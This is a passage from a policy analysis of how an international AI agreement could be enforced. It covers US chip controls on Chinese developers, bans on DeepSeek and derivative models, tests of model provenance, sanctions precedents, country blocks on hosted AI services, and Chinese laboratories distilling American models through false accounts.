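Capacity limits also miss a developer that uses several unconnected data centres in turn. It could train for ten days in Thailand, save the model, and continue in Brazil. Each site would stay under the limit, and only records shared between cloud companies or inspection of the work itself would reveal that the runs were part of the same project. Members could copy the American licensing system, but a low treaty limit would also require the workload checks that MIRI proposes.

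### The first weeks

Companies reacted before the deadline, much as PartyGaming left the American market before banks had to block its payments. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. Delayed contracts may still go ahead if BIS grants licences, so the total may overstate what Chinese developers have permanently lost.

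The effect on Chinese models is less certain. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published on 26 November, relies on people familiar with two Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The chip rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing.

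Both companies' sources were making forecasts a week after the rule took effect, almost three months before existing services needed a licence. Z.AI's existing delay is not evidence about the rule. But Moonshot's forecast suggests that it lacks enough chips at home, because a company with enough would not expect to take twice as long. This fits Leong's description of Moonshot and DeepSeek as more limited by computing than by money.

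Developers can partly make up for lost computing with better design. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion. AIAIAI.FYI also reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may train at home and use foreign data centres to answer customers' requests. That would save scarce domestic chips for training, although large foreign clusters would need a licence for this work too.

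The Business Times reported that Asian data-centre operators were sounding out American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. The fall could have many causes, but it suggests that the owners can refill most of their space at a small discount. Their losses from obeying the rule may therefore be modest, which would make it easier to sustain.

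Host governments now have to decide how far to help enforce the American controls. The Business Times reported that Malaysia planned to warn its data centres about companies the United States had blacklisted. The newspaper also carried a New York Times finding that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Singapore had already detained the Megaspeed executive. Both countries have built large data-centre industries on American chips, so they have good reason to cooperate. The United States can put the same pressure on them that members of an AI agreement could put on a small host country.

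Blacklisting works better against intermediaries than against large developers. A chip reseller such as Megaspeed depends on supply from Nvidia, so an Entity List designation can end its business, whereas a large developer would lose only one of several sources. A replacement reseller is easy to register but harder to finance. To order billions of dollars' worth of servers, it needs lenders, a data centre operator and a supplier willing to trust it, and after the Megaspeed case all three are likely to scrutinise unknown buyers more closely.

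### Does denial speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls have defeated their own purpose. They write that after more than three years of restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, and Chinese developers had reached or approached the frontier at a fraction of the cost. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, the share of traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. They suggest that the controls caused much of this by forcing China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry.

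Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly with American chips. Their progress is weak evidence of what effective denial would do, because the controls never fully cut off their access. DeepSeek trained on a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the rules. Other companies rented Blackwells in Indonesia and Japan, and if Grunewald is right, smuggled and rented chips supplied almost half of China's AI computing. The OpenRouter figures show which models developers choose when price matters and anyone can host the model, so they reveal little about how fast China could train the next one.

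It is also unclear whether American policy determines how hard China tries to replace foreign chips. The Institute for Security and Technology found that allowing chip sales did not appear to alter China's push to replace foreign technology. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. DeepLearning.AI's *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* treats this as proof that the American controls backfired, but also notes that the order came soon after Washington had begun to relax them. That timing suggests Beijing had reasons beyond the latest restriction. The earlier bans may still have convinced it that American supply could stop at any time, and reopening sales would not remove that concern.

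China's chip output is the best test of the objection, but public figures on it are poor. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending his own controls, and his figure doesn't cover other Chinese manufacturers. Output has probably grown since. SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers had brought in several times 200,000 Nvidia chips in total by late 2026. Chinese factories also lack ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and have restricted access to foreign memory, which limits both the quality and the number of chips they can make.

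Developers' behaviour also suggests that China was far from self-sufficient in AI chips in late 2026, although its own industry could supply part of its needs. Chinese companies paid over a billion dollars for chips in Japan, and Moonshot expects to slow down badly without foreign computing. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves say that the H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best chip, beat the domestic alternatives.

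The objection is stronger over a longer period. Suppose a ban takes away half of a country's AI computing, and domestic factories then increase what is left by 20% a year. The country would need almost four years to recover. If the ban also frightens its government into investing enough to raise growth to 40%, recovery would still take about two years, but after that the members would have nothing left to withhold.

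Two years might be enough to improve safety methods or persuade a reluctant state to negotiate an AI agreement, but it would not support a halt that had to last for decades. This is another reason for the tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in MIRI's draft.

China's refusal of the H200 raises a separate difficulty for an agreement that rewards members with access to chips. Moonshot would probably value that access highly, but Beijing decides whether to sign.

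## Bans on DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Chip controls can delay a model's development but have no effect on one that already exists. Once an outside developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), nobody can recall the copies. Governments have had to deal with this since 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model. They began by banning the company's app. The United States has since also ordered its civilian agencies to remove products that other companies built on DeepSeek's models.

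### App stores and government devices

DeepSeek offered R1 both as a free app, which ran on the company's servers in China, and as weights that people could run on their own machines. At the end of January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's regulator got the company to suspend new downloads of the app in February, and the app returned in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Both regulators objected to how the company handled personal data. They had no reason to pursue copies of R1 that people ran on their own machines, because those copies send no data to China.

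Governments also banned DeepSeek from their own equipment. South Korea restricted it on government computers that February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* records that the governor banned it from state devices and networks on 11 February, citing unencrypted data and a failure to block harmful prompts. Texas and New York issued similar bans. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one state order that applied to anyone on a state wireless network, including visitors with their own phones. Bills in Georgia and Kansas would have covered other Chinese models too. At the federal level, the Commerce Department and the Navy made their own rules,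 according to Farrell's *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (2026).

Device bans are easy to enforce because the government manages the devices. Its technicians can block an app and the addresses it contacts. They have much less control over software that a supplier runs on its own servers, and by 2026 that software could easily contain a Chinese model.

### The Homeland Security order

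The broadest American ban so far is an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued under a 2018 law, which set up a council to review suppliers that might endanger national security. After the council makes a recommendation, DHS can exclude the supplier from civilian agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence can do the same for defence and intelligence agencies. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that Congress had already banned DeepSeek and certain other foreign AI products in the 2026 defence act.

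The DHS order on DeepSeek has a release date of 24 July 2026, but the department disclosed it only in October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" from their systems, or seek an exception. The order does not cover national security systems.

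An agency had 60 days to ask the government's cybersecurity agency for an exception, with a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical mission. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. In that case, a software supplier that first heard of the order in October would have been too late to ask its customer to apply.

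Most of the risks DHS listed come from DeepSeek's own servers, where Chinese authorities could obtain what American officials type. Running the weights on an American server removes that risk. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which would affect a local copy too. Weights in the usual modern file format are only numbers and cannot run code by themselves, but a model can still write flawed code. The security company CrowdStrike tested R1's weights in 2025 and found severe flaws in 19% of the programs it wrote. The figure rose to 27% when CrowdStrike said in the request that the program was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

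*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking third-party products that use DeepSeek as a major challenge. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic until they have removed DeepSeek completely. Monitoring could reveal an app that contacts a server in China, but an American supplier's product that runs a copy of R1 in Virginia would look like any other American service.

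The words "developed using" are also very broad. Read literally, they could cover payroll software that contains no AI if one of its programmers wrote code with DeepSeek's help. DHS presumably did not mean that, since nobody could check, just as customs officers could not tell which circuit boards had been cleaned with CFCs.

Johnson (2026) points out in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names. An agency could therefore replace DeepSeek with a model from Moonshot or Alibaba without breaking the order. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

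### Proposals that would go further

According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, Senate bill S. 765 would ban the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or a company High Flyer owns. An American company's service built on R1 appears to fall outside this definition, although the DHS order covers such a service.

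The Senate's draft defence act for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), includes a section 1651 on "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence". The section after it covers a bill of materials for AI, which is a list of the components in a system. Such a list would help a buyer enforce a ban on derivative models if suppliers filled it in honestly. In mid-July Democrats voted against opening debate on the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

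A procurement ban protects only the government's own systems. To keep a model out of the private market, a government needs trade or sanctions law. The United States had not put DeepSeek on the Entity List by June 2026, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). Listing would restrict exports to DeepSeek but would not in itself forbid anyone to download R1.

On 21 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened a stronger measure, saying that the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), this came days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The day before Bessent's statement, Axios had reported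 that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, but officials distanced themselves from the report. Bot Mutiny reports that in September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models for distillation. The accusation gives the Treasury a possible case for sanctions, though in July it had only threatened them.

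The United States set a precedent for a ban covering the private market in June 2024, when the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the country, including inside other companies' products. It also made Kaspersky stop sending updates to American customers that September. Antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, so even people who kept their copies had a reason to switch. Model weights, however, work without updates, so R1 will answer questions in 2030 exactly as it did in 2025, although much better models will exist by then.

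### What happened to R1's weights

R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A fast office connection can download them in an hour and a half, and a cheap hard drive can store them. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies, and explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's answers.

People mainly got the weights from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models for the public. A member state could order such a site to remove a banned model and check compliance by visiting the page. This would stop casual users and make companies hesitate, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded or those on sites in non-member states. According to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, developers had put more than 500 derivatives of R1 on the site within days of its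 release, and people had downloaded these 2.5 million times.

A member could make possession illegal, but it would struggle to find offenders. Running R1 takes far less hardware than training it. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what R1 needs. Within about ten days of R1's release, Unsloth, a small software company, compressed the model to 131 gigabytes, small enough to fit on two H100s, with some loss of quality. The draft's limits on computation would therefore do little to stop people using a model that a developer outside the agreement had already trained.

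Most companies don't want to run a 670-gigabyte model themselves, so they pay a cloud company to do it. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalogue nine days after the release, and Amazon followed the next day. A ban would work best against cloud hosting, because a few large companies dominate the business, advertise the models they offer, and have too much to lose to defy the law. A regulator could confirm in an afternoon that R1 had gone from their catalogues.

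A customer can also rent bare machines and load its own copy of a banned model. To find it, the cloud company would have to inspect the customer's files or work, which is also why the American rule on rented computing is hard to enforce. Smaller hosts in non-member states could also serve customers, although a member could block them as it would any other foreign hosted service.

In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had further trained to answer questions that China censors. Perplexity hosted the model for its own customers and published the new weights. The DHS order would presumably cover R1 1776 because Perplexity built it directly on DeepSeek's model, even though Perplexity had removed the censorship, one of the features that American officials dislike.

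Six smaller models that DeepSeek published with R1 are harder to classify. DeepSeek made them by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples that it had produced largely with R1. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, has the structure of Llama, an American model from Meta, but learned its style of reasoning from DeepSeek's examples. A ban that covered only copies of DeepSeek's weights would not cover it. A ban on every model trained on DeepSeek's answers would be too broad, because people post those answers online and other developers collect them with the rest of the web. Members would need a threshold, such as a minimum share of training data that came from the banned model, and developers would have to keep records of that share.

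When a model is sold inside another product, the buyer may not know where it came from. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes tools for programmers, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after a user noticed Kimi's name in the data that the product sent. If Cursor had changed that one label, the user would have had little evidence of the model's origin.

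A government can at least require its suppliers to declare which models they use. A contractor that lies to the US government to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act, and an employee can bring the case and receive a share of the money recovered. This is probably a better check than any technical test, but it only works if an employee knows about the lie. A supplier that buys a component from another company may also make a false declaration in good faith.

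### How well tests of origin work

If a supplier denies using a banned model, an inspector can compare the two. The result depends on what the supplier did to the model and on whether the inspector can see its weights or only put questions to it:

| Change to the banned model | Evidence in the weights | Evidence in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Identical files | Very similar, unless the supplier has added instructions |
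| Compression | The same pattern of numbers, stored less precisely | Nearly the same |
| Further training | Most numbers close to the original | A statistical resemblance, which fades with more training |
| Merging with a related model | A blend of the two | A partial resemblance to each |
| Distillation into a different model | The other model's numbers | Possibly some shared habits and mistakes |

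The simplest check compares hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single number in a file changes its hash, so a supplier could defeat this check by accident. Better methods compare the structure of the weights. *HuRef* (Zeng et al., 2023) found that after a model's initial training, even substantial further training barely changes the overall direction of its parameters. An inspector who can see the weights therefore has a good chance of recognising an ordinary derivative.

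Outside parties can still disagree about what a match between two models proves. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in a Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and concluded that Huawei had built on Qwen. Huawei denied this, and critics argued that unrelated models could score as highly by the same method. A regulator that wanted to fine a company would need a test whose error rate it could defend in court.

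Testing from answers alone is less certain. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measured how often a suspect model picked the same next words as its supposed parent, and compared this with the agreement between unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. However, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of R1's size, and their makers were not trying to hide the models' origins.

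The share of correct accusations would also fall if few products used the banned model. Suppose a test detects 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other products. If 200 of 1,000 products contain the banned model, the test flags 170 of them and 8 others. If only 10 contain it, the test flags eight or nine of them and about ten others. Positive results therefore become less reliable as a ban reduces use of the model. Members should use such tests to choose which companies to inspect, then demand the weights and training records, rather than impose fines based on the test alone.

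### How widely people use Chinese open models

Any general ban would now affect many people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16% for American models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt et al., 2025) reported that 63% of new derivative models on the site in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. The 61% share on OpenRouter that Graylin and Rosenwasser report for 2026 suggests that developers have kept moving toward Chinese models.

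These numbers don't measure the American or European market, because Hugging Face and OpenRouter have users all over the world, and OpenRouter's users tend to choose on price. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, since one company's automated systems may download it thousands of times and a single downloaded copy can serve a million customers.

By contrast, Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Chinese open models accounted for only about 1% of large companies' use of language models at the end of 2025. That share has probably grown. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Chinese models were becoming increasingly popular with American businesses because they were good enough and much cheaper. If large companies still use them only a little, a ban would disrupt members little but would also do little harm to Chinese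 developers. It would mainly affect start-ups and researchers, who have less money for alternatives and fewer lawyers to warn them about the rules.

### Tornado Cash and sanctions on software

The United States has tried once before to sanction software that nobody could take down. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools cryptocurrency from many users, so outsiders can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned it, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

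Companies complied immediately. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, removed the Tornado Cash project and suspended its developers' accounts. A month later the Treasury said Americans could still copy the source code, publish it and teach with it, as long as they did not use Tornado Cash for a prohibited transaction. The programs kept running on Ethereum because in 2020 their developers had given up the power to change them.

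Six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash sued over the US sanctions on it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own the programs at issue because nobody could alter them or stop others from using them. They accepted that North Korean hackers could exploit this gap in the law, but considered it Congress's job to close it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

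DeepSeek would have a weaker case than the Tornado Cash users. It is a company with staff, bank accounts and customers, and the ruling does not stop the Treasury from sanctioning a company. It is less clear whether the published weights count as DeepSeek's property. DeepSeek offers them under a licence, which implies a claim of ownership, but it has given everyone permission to use them and cannot stop anyone in practice. A user in Texas who runs a copy without paying or contacting DeepSeek could reasonably argue that none of the company's property is involved. No court has decided this question for model weights.

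The sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that deposits fell by 68% in the first 30 days. *The Impact of Sanctions on Decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), which followed transactions on three blockchains, found that the decline lasted and that activity recovered only partly after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. So a ban can drive most users away from software that nobody can switch off, at least for a time.

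Open model weights would probably be more resistant to sanctions than Tornado Cash was. A mixer hides each user among the others, so it becomes less useful as people leave. Ethereum transactions are also public, and an exchange can refuse money that has passed through Tornado Cash. A model works just as well when only one company uses it, and its output carries no public record of where it came from. The fall in Tornado Cash deposits is therefore better evidence of how banks and large software companies would react than of what a determined engineer would do with a copy of DeepSeek's R1.

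### The exemption for informational materials

Congress added another limit to American sanctions law in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The government may not use the president's emergency economic powers to regulate or prohibit the import of "information or informational materials", whatever the format. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs and compact discs. People import published weights by downloading a file of numbers, so a company could argue that the weights qualify. The government could answer that a model is more like software than a book, because people use it to do work rather than read it.

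TikTok used this exemption successfully in 2020, when two federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app, partly because its users exchange informational materials. The Treasury has traditionally applied the exemption only to finished works, not to services made to order. On that reading, it could forbid Americans to pay DeepSeek for its hosted service or a custom model, but downloading existing weights for free might remain legal.

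The exemption restricts only the president's emergency powers, so Congress can bypass it with a new law. It did so for TikTok in 2024, when it required the owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A law against downloading weights would also have to comply with the constitutional protection of free speech. A law regulating commercial hosting and sale would be more likely to survive than one punishing people for having a file. Procurement bans like the DHS order avoid these problems because a government may choose what it buys.

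### Would a ban starve the developer?

Critics who call such bans futile point out that nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. Supporters reply that a ban doesn't need to reach every copy if it ends commercial use and so deprives the developer of money for its next model. The Tornado Cash and offshore gambling cases support their view that companies would comply. Their argument about money is weaker, because open-weight developers earn little from most of the use that a ban would stop.

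Suppose a developer outside the agreement earns $400 million a year from its hosted service in member states. American cloud companies earn another $500 million by hosting the same weights and pay the developer nothing. A ban on the developer's service that blocks 90% of these sales costs it $360 million a year. Extending the ban to the weights costs the cloud companies $500 million and the developer nothing directly. If the developer's licence entitled it to a tenth of the cloud companies' revenue, the extension would cost it $50 million.

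Leaving the weights legal could make the ban on the service easier to enforce. A company that can buy the same model from Microsoft has no reason to break the law by paying the developer. If members ban both, some of those customers will look for a foreign reseller, and part of what they pay will go to the developer.

Banning the weights would still hurt a developer indirectly. Downloads build its reputation, and outside programmers find its mistakes and adapt their tools to its models for free. The developer would lose much of that reputation and help if companies in member states stopped using the models. The loss would build up over years and is hard to measure. It would matter less to DeepSeek than to most developers because High Flyer's trading profits can pay for its research.

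A ban could also change whether developers release their weights. A developer that releases weights to attract customers in member states would have less reason to do so if it could no longer sell to them. But a developer that members have already banned loses no sales there by giving its model away, and it may welcome the chance to undercut the companies that stayed inside the agreement. Moonshot and DeepSeek earn money abroad, and a ban could make them either more or less likely to release weights.

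Whether members can tolerate private copies also depends on their aims. If they mainly want to protect their own developers from unfair competition, private copies matter little, because companies that follow the rules lose few sales to hobbyists and old weights become less competitive every month. Private copies are a more serious problem if members fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single copy is enough and the model does not become safer when better ones appear. Only penalties that take effect before the developer publishes the model help against that danger.

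## Blocking hosted AI services by country

The provider of a hosted service can cut off a customer at any time, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. Governments have ordered providers to block users, and providers have on their own initiative refused to serve whole countries. In June 2026 the US government ordered one company to keep two models from all foreigners worldwide.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

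On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy from 1 April and restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 GitHub users who programmed in Italy, where the block had suddenly cut off an AI service, with 6,407 in neighbouring Austria and France, where it was still available. The study mainly counted releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on an average day. On the first two working days of the block, the Italian figure fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about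 half, relative to the other countries. Over the next three working days, there was no significant difference.

The halving of output means that, among the roughly 960 Italian programmers who listed an organisation, about a dozen fewer published a release each day. Of the economists' eight comparisons for those two days, only this one was statistically significant. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no measurable loss. Employees may have needed longer to get round the block on an office computer, although the data cannot show this.

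Italians looked for ways around the ChatGPT block. On the first working day, Google's index of searches about VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher in Italy than expected from the trend in other EU countries. Over the week, it was 21 points higher on average. Use of harder-to-detect connections to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about a tenth. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers recovered so quickly because they had evaded the block. That is plausible, but people who search for VPNs don't necessarily use them, and nobody counted how many Italians kept using ChatGPT.

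The findings of newer studies of the same block are less simple. In a later paper with a larger sample, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work. They also note that Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% just after the block began. It also found that searches for VPNs stayed high during the block and returned to normal when it ended. These estimates count people who evaded the block as having lost ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did lose it was probably larger.

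When Italy's block began, ChatGPT was four months old and had few close rivals, so Italians who wanted something as good had to evade the block or wait. Today a blocked user can switch to another chatbot in a minute, and most people would probably do that before they paid for a VPN. People would again have a reason to evade a block if an AI agreement held back members' own models, because the outside developer's model could then be much better than any legal one.

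OpenAI also cooperated by checking where its users were and turning away those in Italy. An outside developer that wanted customers in member countries would have no reason to cooperate, so members would have to rely on internet providers and payment companies instead.

### Casual users and companies

VPNs mainly help individuals get around a block. A student in Milan who uses one to get help with an essay loses little if the provider closes the account. A bank in Milan would need invoices, a contract that protects its customers' data, and technical support, and it could not get these through a secret subscription even if it faced no risk of a fine. Some of its staff may still use the blocked service privately.

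This difference strongly affects how much income a block removes. Suppose an outside developer earns $240 million a year in member states from a million individual subscribers and $1 billion from companies. If a third of the individual sales but only 2% of the company sales continue after a block, the developer keeps $100 million, or 8% of its income there, while a developer that sold only to individuals would keep a third. The developer in the earlier example would need to keep two thirds to break even by staying outside.

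A few companies want only a model's answers, so they can do without the invoices, support and legal cover that other companies need. These include AI developers that train their own models on a rival's answers, who account for most of the measured evasion.

### What a provider can check

A provider that wants to keep people out can check much more than their internet address:

| Check | What the provider examines | Whom it stops | Who may still get through |
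|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The country a connection appears to come from | Casual users who make no effort | VPN users |
| Payment | The country of the card or bank account | Most paying individuals in the blocked country | Users of free services; people with accounts abroad |
| Identity | Official documents | Most individuals; sellers of accounts in bulk | People who sign up on someone else's behalf |
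| Ownership | Company registers and shareholders | Subsidiaries that need a contract | Companies that hide their owners |
| Pattern of use | The volume, timing and similarity of requests | Large campaigns to copy a model | Small users with ordinary questions |

Stricter checks also cost the provider more. Many honest customers would rather choose a competitor than send a copy of their passport. Checking who owns a company takes hours of work, which is reasonable for a $1 million contract but not for a $20 subscription. Providers can reduce these costs by starting with simple checks and asking for more only when an account looks suspicious. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, demands proof of identity when it sees signs that an account is reselling access or operating from an unsupported country.

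These checks are more useful for keeping outsiders from using members' models than for keeping members' residents from using an outsider's model. A provider that obeys the members' laws can run every check, but an outside provider is the party the members are trying to block.

### Refusing Chinese customers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. According to RTÉ, some people there use VPNs to reach ChatGPT or Claude anyway, and the lack of American services has spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Refusing to serve a country therefore protects its developers from foreign competition at home, much as a tariff would.

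Chinese companies could also use Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic ended this in September 2025, when it announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would refuse any company controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever the company operated. The rule includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from those regions. A Singapore company would lose access if a Beijing firm held 60% of its shares. Anthropic could still refuse it at 45% if the Beijing firm controlled it in some other way.

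The rule resembles the American headquarters rule for chips, except that a private company wrote it into its terms of service and can enforce it only by closing accounts or suing. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes it as the first public decision by a major American AI company to refuse customers because of who owns them, and puts the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

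An ownership rule should work on a subsidiary that sells ordinary products, because its parent's name appears in public accounts and its lawyers will read the terms. The rule is much less effective against a laboratory willing to use false names.

### False accounts and distillation

Distillation is a normal training method when a company uses its own models or has permission. American developers object to rivals that do it secretly and on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 false accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, and reported that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24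 hours.

The numbers then grew. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 false accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories and raised its figure for Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals over different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare:

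| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax, appear in the report mainly because they got Claude's answers through intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations, so it could get some of its data without an account that Anthropic could close.

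The five laboratories in the table together account for about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February figure. Better detection may explain part of the increase. But the September 2025 rule did not keep these developers out, even though several of them were, or belonged to, the kind of company it targeted.

Individual accounts can look harmless. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days come to about 26 a day for each account, which a busy programmer could reach. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day for each. Those customers thought Moonshot's Kimi model was answering them. A limit on requests per account would miss such campaigns unless it was so low that ordinary customers hit it too. Providers have to compare accounts with one another and look for similar requests, shared payment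 details or matching timing.

Almost all these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses and supports tighter export controls on China. On 8 September the US government backed the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named five of the seven laboratories Anthropic accuses, all but Xiaomi and SenseTime, and added StepFun. They said that these six had been copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that the copying was the core of their development strategy.

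If the agencies are right, part of China's progress came from American models, so that progress is weaker evidence that chip controls have failed than Graylin and Rosenwasser suppose. Anthropic makes this argument and adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. It is hard to establish how much of the progress came from distillation. A count of exchanges measures how much a laboratory took from American models but not how much its own models improved, and the same laboratories have also published their own research.

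Chip controls do not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation reduces the computing needed to reach the same ability, so a developer outside the agreement could come closer to the frontier with the chips it already has. This matters most while members' models are better than the outsider's. If members stopped training and an outside developer overtook them, it would have little left to learn from their models.

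### What the October 2026 defences achieved

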